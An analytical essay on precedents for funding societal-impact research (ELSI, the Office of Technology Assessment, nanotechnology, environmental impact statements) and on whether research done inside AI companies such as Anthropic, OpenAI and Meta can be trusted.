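Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomes the attempt to count false alarms but rejects the team's method. Cox argues that the team labelled many uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating some disputed statistical associations as proven causes and regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. In Cox's view, these criteria would hide false alarms even if there were many. The team replied in the same journal, and the later chapter concedes that other researchers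 might sort the cases somewhat differently.

The definition also has critics. In an article on Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance, a group hostile to what it sees as a culture of precaution, objects that a scare counts only if a regulator acted on it. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but large studies later found none. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so the definition excludes this scare, but frightened parents still had fewer children vaccinated. A weak study of AI could do similar damage by frightening people away from a useful chatbot, and a count of mistaken regulations would not include that harm.

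The figure of 4 in 88 is a poor estimate of how often warnings are wrong, because more than a third of the cases were unsettled and 11 had involved no regulation at all. Of the 32 cases the team considered settled, 4 were false, or one in eight. Even that share comes from a list of controversies that critics had chosen, which leaves out useful products that nobody developed because they feared regulation. The review does show that well-known accusations of over-regulation often fail on inspection.

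#### When caution was costly

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the entire population. No pandemic occurred, but about 40 million Americans had been vaccinated when officials suspended the programme because the vaccine appeared to raise the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases of the syndrome, including six deaths.

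The federal government spent over $100 million on the programme, states and cities spent about $24 million, and lawsuits probably cost another $100 million. The cheaper of the two previous flu pandemics, in 1968, had killed 33,000 people in the country and cost it $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented half the financial losses in a similar pandemic, the programme was worth its eventual cost of roughly $224 million as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 11%. Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew.

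The government passed over a cheaper precaution. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The committee barely discussed this, partly because its chairman feared that distribution would take too long. Stockpiling would still have cost money, but it would have spared 40 million people an injection they turned out not to need. Four years later, Collingridge recommended this sort of reversible decision.

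More research would not have prevented any of the four false alarms, according to Hansen and Tickner. New research started the saccharin alarm by showing that the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats. Later work indicated that the mechanism probably doesn't apply to humans, and the warning labels were removed. A funder who pays for early warnings should therefore keep some money to retest them. Mazur, who compared true and false warnings with 30 to 50 years of hindsight, says that a false alarm damages regulators' credibility and leaves them less able to deal with the next risk.

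### Companion chatbots and young workers

Companion chatbots, which play a friend, partner or fictional character, spread before anyone had good evidence about their effects. Character.AI opened its service to the public in September 2022. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), which reported one of the first large trials, came out two and a half years later. In the trial, nearly 1,000 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks, and those who chose to use it most were lonelier at the end. OpenAI's grants for research on teenagers came after that.

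By then many young people were using the products. In a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion (404 Media, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, November 2026). Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but like other surveys, this one doesn't establish whether the AI use caused it.

In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. Other families filed similar suits. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the Florida case proceed, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant that had licensed its technology, agreed to settle several of the cases. Because of the settlements, no court decided whether a chatbot had caused those deaths. Suicide usually has several causes, and even a full trial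 might not have separated them.

In November 2025, the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It acted after lawsuits and public pressure rather than after a study had measured the harm. That may have been a sensible precaution, since the company could reverse it if later research was reassuring. But some teenagers presumably lost something they valued, and nobody had measured that loss either.

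Character.AI, once valued at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The lawsuits may have contributed, but companies also fail because of competition or high running costs, so the bankruptcy doesn't show that the company failed because it ignored early warnings. It also isn't evidence of how the product affected its users. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says the service will continue and under-18s' accounts will not transfer.

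There is more early evidence about young workers, but it is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, August 2026). The Banque de France found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total headcount (*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, October 2026). Head Topics reported that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring had also dropped in jobs with little exposure (*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026).

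These results measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. The American figure is a gap between groups. It would be 19% if exposed jobs fell from 100 to 81 while other jobs stayed at 100, or if exposed jobs stayed at 100 while other jobs grew to 123. Young people would have lost work only in the first case. The French figure measures hiring, which can fall without any loss of jobs. A firm that normally replaces ten of its 100 staff each year will hire only six if nervous employees stay put and only six leave.

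Timing makes the cause hard to identify. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the same year that central banks in all three countries were raising interest rates and technology firms were ending a hiring boom. Those changes would also have hurt young applicants, including in jobs that AI barely affects, which fits the Canadian result. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tried to address this in an earlier paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by comparing more and less exposed workers at the same firms. This comparison rules out problems that affect a whole firm equally, but not a decision to cut back on junior programmers after hiring too many.

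If a government waits for the three countries' evidence to agree, employers may already have cut the junior jobs in which people learn a profession, but if it acts now, it may spend money protecting jobs that AI never threatened. A temporary subsidy for junior hires, introduced in some regions before others, would limit both risks and produce evidence. Meanwhile, researchers could learn more by linking payroll records to data on which firms use AI and when they started, since a real effect should appear after adoption and be weaker at similar firms that did not adopt AI.

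## What happened when other fields set money aside for impact research?

Setting money aside has reliably produced research on the effects of new technologies, but the money alone gave nobody a reason to act on the findings. The Human Genome Project spent up to 5% of its American budget on studying its own implications, and scholars still argue about how much that changed. Congress had an office that assessed technologies at its request until it defunded the office in 1995. Of these arrangements, a 1969 US law has the strongest influence on decisions. It requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. Opponents can sue an agency that does this badly, and the studies can take years.

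### The Human Genome Project

In October 1988 James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, was about to lead the US National Institutes of Health's part in mapping the human genome. He announced at a press conference that some of the budget would fund research on the project's effects on society. *Adapt or perish?*, a history of such programmes, describes the announcement as sudden and unexpected. The research became known as ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications. Its founders had in mind the history of eugenics, including the mass sterilisation programmes of American states, and worried that insurers and employers would turn away people whose genes put them at risk of disease.

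The genome centre at the National Institutes of Health gave ELSI research 3% of its budget at first and 5% from 1991 (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022, *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*). The Department of Energy, the Human Genome Project's other main American funder, committed 3% of its own budget after Al Gore, then a senator, told one of its officials that setting money aside would show whether the department was serious. In 1993 Congress made 5% the centre's legal minimum.

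Five per cent of a young project was not much money, and ELSI's share at the genome centre came to only $1.57 million in 1990. By the end of the 1999 fiscal year the two agencies had spent a total of about $76 million. That is less than half of what Anthropic has set aside for its economic research fund, though inflation explains part of the gap. The programme outlived the genome project and had $23.53 million in 2023, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). Its share stayed between 5.1% and 5.4% from 2018 to 2021, so the minimum Congress set has also roughly capped it.

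Most of the money has gone to academics for projects they proposed themselves. The topics on offer in 1990 ranged from how people respond to news about their own genes, which researchers can study with surveys and interviews, to what counts as a disease, a philosophical question. Only some of this would count as societal impacts research. The programme also spent about $4 million of its $22 million on training in 2020, including places for doctoral students and recent PhDs.

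ELSI's best-known achievement concerns genetic discrimination. In the early 1990s, one of its task forces sent recommendations on insurance to the White House group working on President Clinton's health care bill. The bill failed, but a 1996 law stopped group health insurers from treating a genetic risk as a pre-existing condition in someone who wasn't ill. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers from using genetic information to deny coverage or set premiums, and bars employers from using it in hiring and firing. It doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance.

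Dolan and colleagues call ELSI research an "upstream contributor" to outcomes like these, which seems about right. Supporters of the 2008 law had been introducing bills since 1995, and patients' groups and geneticists lobbied for it, so nobody can say how much later it would have passed without ELSI. The article also lists better consent forms and rules for sharing genetic data among the programme's achievements. The programme funds the centre where Dolan works, which is a reason to treat the list with some caution.

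#### No route to policy

Critics complained early on that ELSI had no way to influence policy. In 1992, a House committee pointed out that the programme mainly supported academic research, and recommended using part of the grant money for a separate commission to advise on policy. An ELSI working group partly filled this gap by running task forces and developing policy options, but it depended on the two agencies that funded the science.

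That dependence caused a public quarrel in 1996. Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson, vetoed a planned anthology on behavioural genetics. The working group's chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned in protest and accused the genome centre of interfering with the group's budget and statements. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions but said its autonomy had limits because it wasn't a free-standing commission. The group lost its advisory role within a year or so. Troy Duster, the sociologist who briefly replaced Andrews, thought the split between science and social consequences should be 50:50 rather than 95:5.

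Watson's own motives may not have helped. Andrews reported Watson saying that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". *Grand Challenges in Global Health*, an article about a later ethics programme, quotes Watson as saying that ELSI "kept us from being attacked." The philosopher Philip Kitcher objected that ELSI concentrated on social consequences and did too little to steer the science itself. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported that ELSI research was widely thought to have affected neither policy nor technical work. That judgment seems too harsh, at least on policy, given the 2008 law.

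Defenders reply that ELSI was never meant to be a commission. Eric Juengst, who ran the programme in its first years, called it an "un-commission". Any American scholar could compete for its grants, and the research stayed close to the science for decades, whereas a commission usually reports once and disbands. Dolan and colleagues add that before ELSI, policymakers had almost no literature to draw on about the social effects of a new technology. They think requiring such a programme to prove a direct effect on policy would be a mistake, but they want the funder to make somebody responsible for passing on its findings.

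This is a good defence of ELSI as scholarship, but it is less convincing for a funder who hopes to prevent harm. Trained people and published work may still be useful years later, when a court or legislature suddenly needs an answer. In 2013, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that companies could not patent naturally occurring genes, and part of the evidence came from a government report that had drawn on ELSI research.

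ELSI scholars often had to write about technologies that barely existed, and some critics feared that the public would believe exaggerated warnings and turn against promising research. Researchers who measure how people use an existing chatbot have less need to speculate, but they face the same temptation to exaggerate when they write up a small effect.

### Nanotechnology

When Congress set up a national programme for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre, it wanted social research to be closer to the science than it had been under ELSI. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) required research on ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology to develop AI that exceeds human capacity. The text in the U.S. Code (2011) also required the programme's interdisciplinary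 research centres to address societal questions, and the programme to consult the public through citizens' panels and similar meetings. Agencies had to combine societal research with technical research only "insofar as possible", which gave them a lot of discretion.

The Act did not set a percentage for impact research. SpaceRef's *Presidents Signs Nanotechnology Bill* (2003) reported that it authorised nearly $3.7 billion over four years, so an ELSI-style 5% would have been about $184 million. Agencies reported spending about 3% of the programme's money on environmental, health and safety research in 2006 and a little over 5% in 2012. Roughly another 2% went to societal research and education, which they counted together.

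Such figures depend on what agencies choose to count. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined 119 projects that agencies had labelled as safety research in 2006 and found that 22 were mainly about something else. An AI company with a spending target would have the same reason to relabel existing work.

The best-known social science project was the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University. The National Science Foundation gave it $6.2 million for its first five years, from 2005, or about $1.2 million a year. That was little more than 0.1% of the average annual sum in the Act.

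The centre tried out "real-time technology assessment", which its director, David Guston, and Daniel Sarewitz had described in 2002. Researchers would work alongside a technology's developers and regularly share their findings with them, rather than predict the technology's effects or wait for them. They would start by studying how society had responded to comparable technologies and by mapping current research to anticipate developments. Meanwhile, they would track what the public knew and wanted. Finally, they would bring scientists and others together to discuss the likely effects and the remaining choices. This was a practical answer to the Collingridge dilemma because it relied on many small corrections rather than one good forecast.

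In 2008 the centre and its partners brought together 74 members of the public at six sites to discuss using technology to enhance human abilities. The participants wrote recommendations, but no agency had to respond to them. The centre also placed social scientists in laboratories, where their influence is much easier to trace than the centre's effect on federal decisions. The same Act pressed agencies to develop nanotechnology and get it to market quickly, so a finding that supported delay would have met resistance. The worst harms people feared from nanotechnology haven't happened, but they may never have been likely, so their absence is poor evidence that the research worked.

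### The Office of Technology Assessment

ELSI scholars and the nanotechnology centre did their research and then looked for an audience, whereas the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) usually began a report because a member of Congress had asked for it. Congress created the office in 1972, partly because members felt outmatched by the president's experts. One complained of being "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive agencies.

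The Office of Technology Assessment could begin an assessment only at the request of a committee chair or its governing board, or after its director consulted the board. The board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, according to the Congressional Research Service's history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Staff typically convened a panel of outside experts and interested groups, hired contractors for specialist work, and wrote a report that laid out options without recommending one.

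The Office of Technology Assessment's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to about $22 million in 1995. By then it had 190 employees and produced around 50 publications a year, according to the American Institute of Physics. That is about $440,000 per publication on average, though a full assessment cost more than a background paper.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) influenced policy with its 1983 review of lie detectors. A House committee asked for the review while the Reagan administration was planning to test more government employees. OTA found little evidence that the machines could screen staff reliably. The administration suspended the testing plan, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants and employees. Other critics had attacked the tests too, so the review was only part of the reason for these changes, but it reached policymakers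 while they were still deciding.

Cases this clear were unusual. *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*, in The Scientist, said the office only occasionally had an identifiable effect on Congress's decisions. *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, a sympathetic fact sheet from the Center for Study of Responsive Law, calls the office's reports vital to Congress's evaluation of the Clean Air Act. Both may be right, because a report can improve a debate without visibly changing a vote.

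Congress closed the office in September 1995, after Republicans won both chambers. Their leaders wanted to save $200 million from a legislative budget of $2.4 billion, and OTA's $22 million was easy to cut. The main argument for closing it was that other agencies could do the same work. Critics had also complained for years that reports arrived too late for the legislation they concerned, and that some were biased. Not all Republicans agreed with the critics. *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995), a tribute by a Republican congressman, praised the office's work as objective and thorough.

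The claim that others would replace OTA proved only partly true. GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, fewer than one a year, although it then set up a larger unit to produce them. The law that created OTA is still in force. In 2019 the House approved $6 million to revive the office, but the final budget did not include the money.

European parliaments adapted the idea. In France, deputies and senators write the parliamentary office's reports themselves, so at least a few legislators know each subject well and have a reason to use the result. Germany's parliament pays an outside research institute to run its office. Britain's office is known for briefings of a few pages, which members can read before a debate. Denmark's board became famous for consensus conferences, where a small panel of ordinary people questions experts and writes its own conclusions.

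These offices cost less than OTA and are less open to the criticism that their advice arrives two years late. They are still vulnerable to politics, because a legislature can always stop paying for advice. The Danish government ended its board's grant in the early 2010s, and the board continued as a private foundation. ELSI, which has a share of funding set by law and doesn't serve a particular client, has lasted for more than 35 years.

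### Environmental impact statements

The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 made impact assessment a legal duty for federal agencies. An impact assessment is an organised study of likely effects, meant to inform a decision. Before an agency builds, funds or permits something with significant environmental effects, it normally has to publish an environmental impact statement. The Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* explains that the agency must consider reasonable alternatives and identify any "irreversible and irretrievable" use of resources.

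The study is therefore meant to come before the decision. The agency may still choose the most damaging option, provided it has properly considered the effects. If it hasn't, people whom the project would harm can ask a court to stop it, whereas ELSI scholars had no comparable power over geneticists.

Agencies complete about 99% of their reviews in forms shorter than a full environmental impact statement, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). The Clean Air Task Force (2026) explains in a guide to the process that the quickest form takes days or weeks. The law allows a year for the middle level, which agencies use when they expect no significant effect or are unsure whether there will be one. Full statements take much longer. The median time for those finished in 2019 was 3.6 years. By 2024 it was 2.2 years, and agencies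 completed 41% within two years.

Nobody knows the total cost of environmental impact statements, because most agencies don't track it. GAO reported in 2014 that the Department of Energy had paid contractors a median of $1.4 million per statement, though a few very expensive ones raised the average to $6.6 million. These figures leave out government staff time and, more importantly, the cost of delay. A one-year delay to a railway that would bring $50 million a year in benefits costs far more than most of these studies.

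The benefits are even harder to measure, and GAO found that agencies described them mostly in words rather than numbers. Supporters of the law often point to the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory in New Mexico, where members of the public noticed that a draft statement had neglected the risk of wildfire. The Department of Energy added an analysis in 1999, and the laboratory began clearing trees around vulnerable buildings. The next year a large fire burned across part of the site. The case shows how a duty to consult outsiders can expose something the experts missed, but one well-chosen example can't establish that the law is worth its cost. Some benefits leave no record because officials redesign a project to avoid having to write a full statement.

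Critics blame the law for delaying housing, railways and clean energy. The Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, responds that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of delay. The Council on Environmental Quality notes that its figures include periods when work on a statement had stopped, sometimes because the applicant or Congress had held it up. Other causes can also delay a project during the same four years, so removing the review might save much less time than that. Still, opponents can sue to enforce the review requirement, which gives officials a reason to write very long documents, and a lawsuit may add time after the review is complete.

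Congress has tried to speed up environmental reviews. In 2023 it set a general deadline of two years for a full environmental impact statement and a limit of 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects. In 2025 it let project sponsors pay 125% of a review's expected cost for a shorter deadline. The same year, the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the rules that had guided every agency for nearly half a century, so agencies now rely on their own procedures.

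The courts have also loosened their supervision. In 2025 the Supreme Court addressed how much a review must cover, for the first time in two decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*. In a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil, the justices held that the agency could leave out the effects of oil drilling and refining at either end of the line. They also told lower courts to defer heavily to agencies' judgements about what to study. Agencies still have to do the studies, but opponents will now find it harder to win a case about a study's quality.

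| | Budget | Independence | Timing | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELSI | 3%, later at least 5%, of the genome centre's budget; $23.5 million in 2023 | Scholars proposed most projects, but the genome centre controlled the money | From the start of the genome project | Contributed to laws on genetic discrimination and to research rules |
| Nanotechnology programme | No fixed share; about $1.2 million a year for the Arizona centre | University researchers with federal grants | During development | Hard to trace, with no duty to respond |
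| Office of Technology Assessment | About $22 million in 1995 | A board split equally between the parties, but Congress could close the office | When Congress asked, though some reports came late | Occasionally clear, as with lie detectors |
| Environmental impact statements | Median of $1.4 million each in contractors' fees at one department | Agencies study their own projects, and courts can review the work | Before approval | Agencies must consider the findings but can reject them |

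### Would a fixed percentage make sense for AI?

Several writers want AI to borrow from the genome project. Nelson's *An ELSI for AI* (2025) proposed applying the project's ELSI approach to AI after a summer of reported harms from chatbots and facial recognition. *Participation at the core* (Making Science Public, 2025) summarises Nelson's four principles as sustained funding, ethical research built into the science, community engagement and rigorous evidence. Coral's *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argued that the genome project is a better model for AI than nuclear weapons are. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* had already asked research agencies to dedicate money to AI's ethical, policy and safety problems while learning from ELSI's mistakes.

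*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and many others, proposes the highest percentage. It calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Most of that would go to technical safety, so it isn't really a proposal for societal impacts research. A closer copy of ELSI comes from another field. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* proposes spending 5% of the budget for research on altering the climate on ELSI studies, which must be independent of the programme they examine.

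A fixed share of a research budget grows with the technology, and officials don't have to defend it from scratch every year. Other governments have found it workable. In 2001 the Dutch government earmarked 4% of a €189 million genomics programme, about €7.6 million, for social and ethical questions, and Norwegian biotechnology and nanotechnology programmes have set aside between 2% and 5%.

All these shares came out of clearly defined public budgets. Making Science Public lists private control among the main ways AI differs from genomics. A rule that covered only government grants for AI would not apply to the firms that train the most widely used models. ELSI had the same weakness on a smaller scale, since its 5% applied to one institute's grants and not to the companies that sold genetic tests.

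A fixed share of a large AI company's spending could be more than impact research can easily absorb. If a company spent $10 billion a year on research and development, 5% would be $500 million, enough for about 3,900 places at the cost of Anthropic's four-month fellowship. With three intakes a year and two fellows per mentor, the company would need around 650 mentors. It could more easily meet the target by relabelling product research as impact research. The whole American ELSI programme costs less than a quarter of 1% of that $10 billion.

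Public AI research programmes could sensibly set aside 3–5% for impact research, preferably with another body choosing the projects. For companies, a fixed sum over several years would work better. It could start small and rise as the supply of mentors and good proposals grows. Researchers could also plan around it, which matters more to them than whether it equals a particular percentage. A percentage would protect against a sudden closure like OTA's only if a contract or law prevented the company from dropping it at will.

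### Who would be bound to listen?

At present, almost nobody has to respond to research on AI's societal impacts. AI companies and foundations fund it without promising to respond, and governments can ignore the results, as Congress often ignored those of its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Nelson (2026) warns in *Field Theory* that social scientists who wait until AI is fully established will only be able to document the consequences. But starting early doesn't oblige anyone to consider their findings.

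A funder can create a modest duty without any new law. Stanford University has required researchers who want money from one of its major AI programmes to complete an ethics and society review before receiving it. A panel reads the proposal and works with the applicants on the risks to society. *ESR* (2021), a paper by the scheme's founders, reports that in surveys and interviews with those researchers, 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their project. People may exaggerate how much they learned from a panel that controls their funding. Even so, the panel had a much better chance than an ELSI scholar of changing a study before it began.

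AI companies could promise something similar. For example, before launching a tutor for schoolchildren, a company could require its product team to publish a reply to the research the company paid for, explaining which recommendations the team will follow and why it rejects the others. The company could still launch the tutor, just as agencies can still go ahead under the environmental law. The promise would be a small burden, but outsiders couldn't enforce it, and a company in a hurry might drop it.

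A legal duty to assess impacts would be firmer. The EU's AI Act has a version of this, which requires public bodies and some companies to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. Requiring a two-year study, like a full environmental statement, for each new model would be far too slow, because many models would be out of date before the study was finished. Such studies would suit slower decisions that are hard to reverse, such as a government's plan to replace its junior court translators or to put an AI tutor in every school. Short reviews could cover the rest, as they already do for about 99% of decisions under the environmental law.

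## Can research done inside or paid for by AI companies be trusted?

Readers can usually trust what an AI company's researchers report, but they can't assume the company has published everything it found. Only the companies have detailed records of how people use their products, so some important studies need their help. The companies also choose which studies to start and which results to release. Former OpenAI staff have complained about how OpenAI makes these choices, and Facebook's history raises further concerns. In drug research, company-funded trials seem about as careful as others but favour the sponsor more often, so reading the papers closely is a poor way to detect bias. An enforceable right to publish and a legal right to the data would protect researchers better.

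### What researchers gain by working inside

Anthropic says its Institute has "access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess", and promises to report candidly on what it learns. The claim is true of usage data, since only Anthropic can run Clio on its users' conversations. This also makes the results hard to check, because nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis on the same conversations.

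Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, now part of the Institute, had nine people in a company of more than 2,000 when Field profiled it for The Verge in December 2025. Deep Ganguli, who leads the team, said its job was to find "inconvenient truths" that technology companies have reasons not to publicise. Senior management rarely assigned its projects. Two recruits who were considering graduate study at MIT worried that they would have less freedom to publish at Anthropic than at a university. Ganguli told them that, in his experience so far, the team could publish even findings that revealed something Anthropic needed to fix.

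This testimony is limited evidence, because anyone who felt silenced might have left or kept quiet, and Anthropic's publicity staff stayed with Field throughout the visit. The team's work also needs the company's approval.

The team's publications are better evidence. The team reported that Anthropic's safety filters had missed the network of spam accounts that Clio found, and team member Miles McCain was "pretty surprised" that they could be so open about the failure. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, a newsletter on the politics of AI, mentions two other unflattering results Anthropic released. In one study, some users regretted personal decisions they had handed over to Claude. In an experiment, junior engineers who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, were not much faster and understood their work less well. That result was awkward to publish because programming is one of Anthropic's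 main markets.

Saunders also points out that Anthropic's reputation depends partly on publishing bad news, so a mildly embarrassing finding can help the company. These papers show that some bad results are published, but not how many are withheld. The pressure to withhold results may grow once a company sells shares to the public, because a damaging study could then lower the share price.

### The complaints at OpenAI

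Tom Cunningham, an economist who helped write a large study of how people use ChatGPT, left OpenAI in September 2025. Sources told WIRED that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). They also said that at least one other economist had left, and that OpenAI had become wary of publishing work on harms such as job losses and preferred to promote positive results, such as an estimate that AI saves its users 40 to 60 minutes a day. Cunningham now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, according to its staff profile, *Tom Cunningham*.

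OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company could discuss hard subjects. But he added that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes as well as study them. That view of a company's duties is reasonable, but it also gives executives a reason to withhold a finding until they know how to respond to it.

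OpenAI's organisation makes this more likely. Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer and a political strategist known for damage control, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. The economists' work once belonged to the AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding that team and reassigning its staff. Brundage, who was leaving, wrote that so many people now reviewed the company's output that it was hard to publish on every topic he cared about. This doesn't prove that Lehane altered any result, but researchers who find that AI is bad for jobs now have to get their findings past the executive responsible for the company's political interests.

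In spring 2026 Jasmine Sun made a more specific allegation in the New York Times. As Saunders recounts it, unnamed sources told Sun that Lehane had killed or sidelined research on five subjects:

- AI's effects on the environment
- the gender gap in ChatGPT use
- the gap between cities and the countryside
- how ChatGPT influences users' career decisions
- long-run economic forecasts

Lehane told Sun that OpenAI wanted "applied physics, not theoretical physics". That could be a fair reason to drop the long-run forecasts, which would have been little better than guesses, but counting how many users live in the countryside is not theoretical work. The sources were anonymous, though, and nobody outside OpenAI has seen the projects, so the projects may have had other weaknesses. OpenAI had evidently been willing to publish figures on gender when the gap was closing. In the 2025 study that Cunningham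 co-wrote, the share of users with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to just over half by mid-2025.

OpenAI still publishes some results that don't help its sales. In August 2026 it released a report on how businesses use ChatGPT. *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question* (Forlini, 2026) pointed out that one small table in the report showed no meaningful link between a firm's revenue per employee and how heavily its employees used ChatGPT. The revenue figures came from before the firms adopted ChatGPT, so they couldn't have shown whether using it increased revenue. A more useful study would have tracked revenue after adoption.

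Two of the report's five authors were professors at Columbia and Wharton whom OpenAI had paid as contractors. The report disclosed this in a footnote, but a reader who saw only the universities' names would have thought the report more independent than it was.

In *The “How” and “Why”*, OpenAI's economists describe how they choose subjects. Their list includes layoffs and the distribution of economic power, so they intend to study uncomfortable questions. They don't explain who approves their papers.

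Job security also matters. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three researchers, who worked on safety rather than social effects, over what it called a "breach of trust". According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the three said their dismissal would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns, and the company defended its decision. Whoever is right, an outside researcher on a one-year residency has even less protection than a permanent employee.

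Companies also shape the evidence by leaving some questions largely unstudied. The AI Disclosures Project (2025) reviewed 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American academic institutions. Fewer than one in twenty of the companies' papers examined what happens after people and businesses start using a system. Some imbalance is expected because most company researchers work on building models, but the companies are also the ones with the data on how people use their systems.

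### What happened at Facebook

Meta studied Instagram's effects on teenagers years before the public saw the results. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave internal documents to the Wall Street Journal. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems in the research, more of the girls who struggled with the problem thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt.

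Both sides had a point. The researchers had asked teenagers what they thought Instagram did to them, which is weak evidence of its actual effects. But outsiders could have made that criticism in 2019 if Meta had published the work, and somebody could have run a better study.

In 2020, researchers at Meta and the survey firm Nielsen asked people to stop using Facebook for a week, in a study called Project Mercury. Those who stopped felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, according to a court filing by American school districts that Reuters reported in November 2025. The filing alleges that Meta then ended the work and blamed the result on negative media coverage. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. The objection has some merit, because participants who have read that Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better without it, but if Meta had wanted the answer, it could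 have designed a second study to address the problem.

Lawyers now use Meta's internal research against it. Unfortunately, this gives other companies a reason not to study their effects on teenagers, because the findings could be used against them in court. American chemical makers had the same reason not to test their products under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. Critics who punish a company for having done research, rather than for hiding or ignoring it, make other companies less likely to do any.

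Academics had tried to get Facebook's data openly through Social Science One, which Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford launched in 2018. Charitable foundations would pay, outside academics would choose the projects, and Facebook would have no veto over publication. But Facebook controlled the data. Citing privacy, it didn't release the main dataset until February 2020, and by then some funders had threatened to leave. The dataset covered about 38 million web links that people had shared, with random noise added to the counts to protect individuals.

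In 2021 an Italian researcher noticed that the data Facebook had given researchers didn't match figures it had published elsewhere. The company had accidentally left out about half its American users, those whose political leanings it couldn't detect. Researchers had been working with the faulty data for more than a year. They had the right to publish their findings, but it was of little use when they couldn't check the data.

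A later project gave academics better data. Meta let outside researchers study the 2020 American election by running experiments on Facebook and Instagram users, including the six-week trial by Allcott and colleagues. Meta didn't pay the academics, and they had the final say over their papers, but they still depended on Meta's staff, who alone could handle the raw data. Michael Wagner, whom the project hired as an independent observer, judged the research sound but called the arrangement "independence by permission".

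In one of these experiments, the researchers gave some users a chronological feed instead of their normal one, and those users saw more content from untrustworthy sources. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Facebook's emergency changes to its normal feed around the election had reduced misinformation. The normal feed therefore looked better in the comparison than it would have in an ordinary month. A chatbot company could just as easily change its model during a study, and an outside researcher might never know.

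### What sponsorship does to drug research

Nobody has measured how company funding affects research on AI's social impacts, but medicine has decades of evidence on the same question. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by funder. It was published by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the treatment worked. If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a treatment, about 64 of every 100 company-funded ones would. Company-funded studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion, and their conclusions matched their own results less often.

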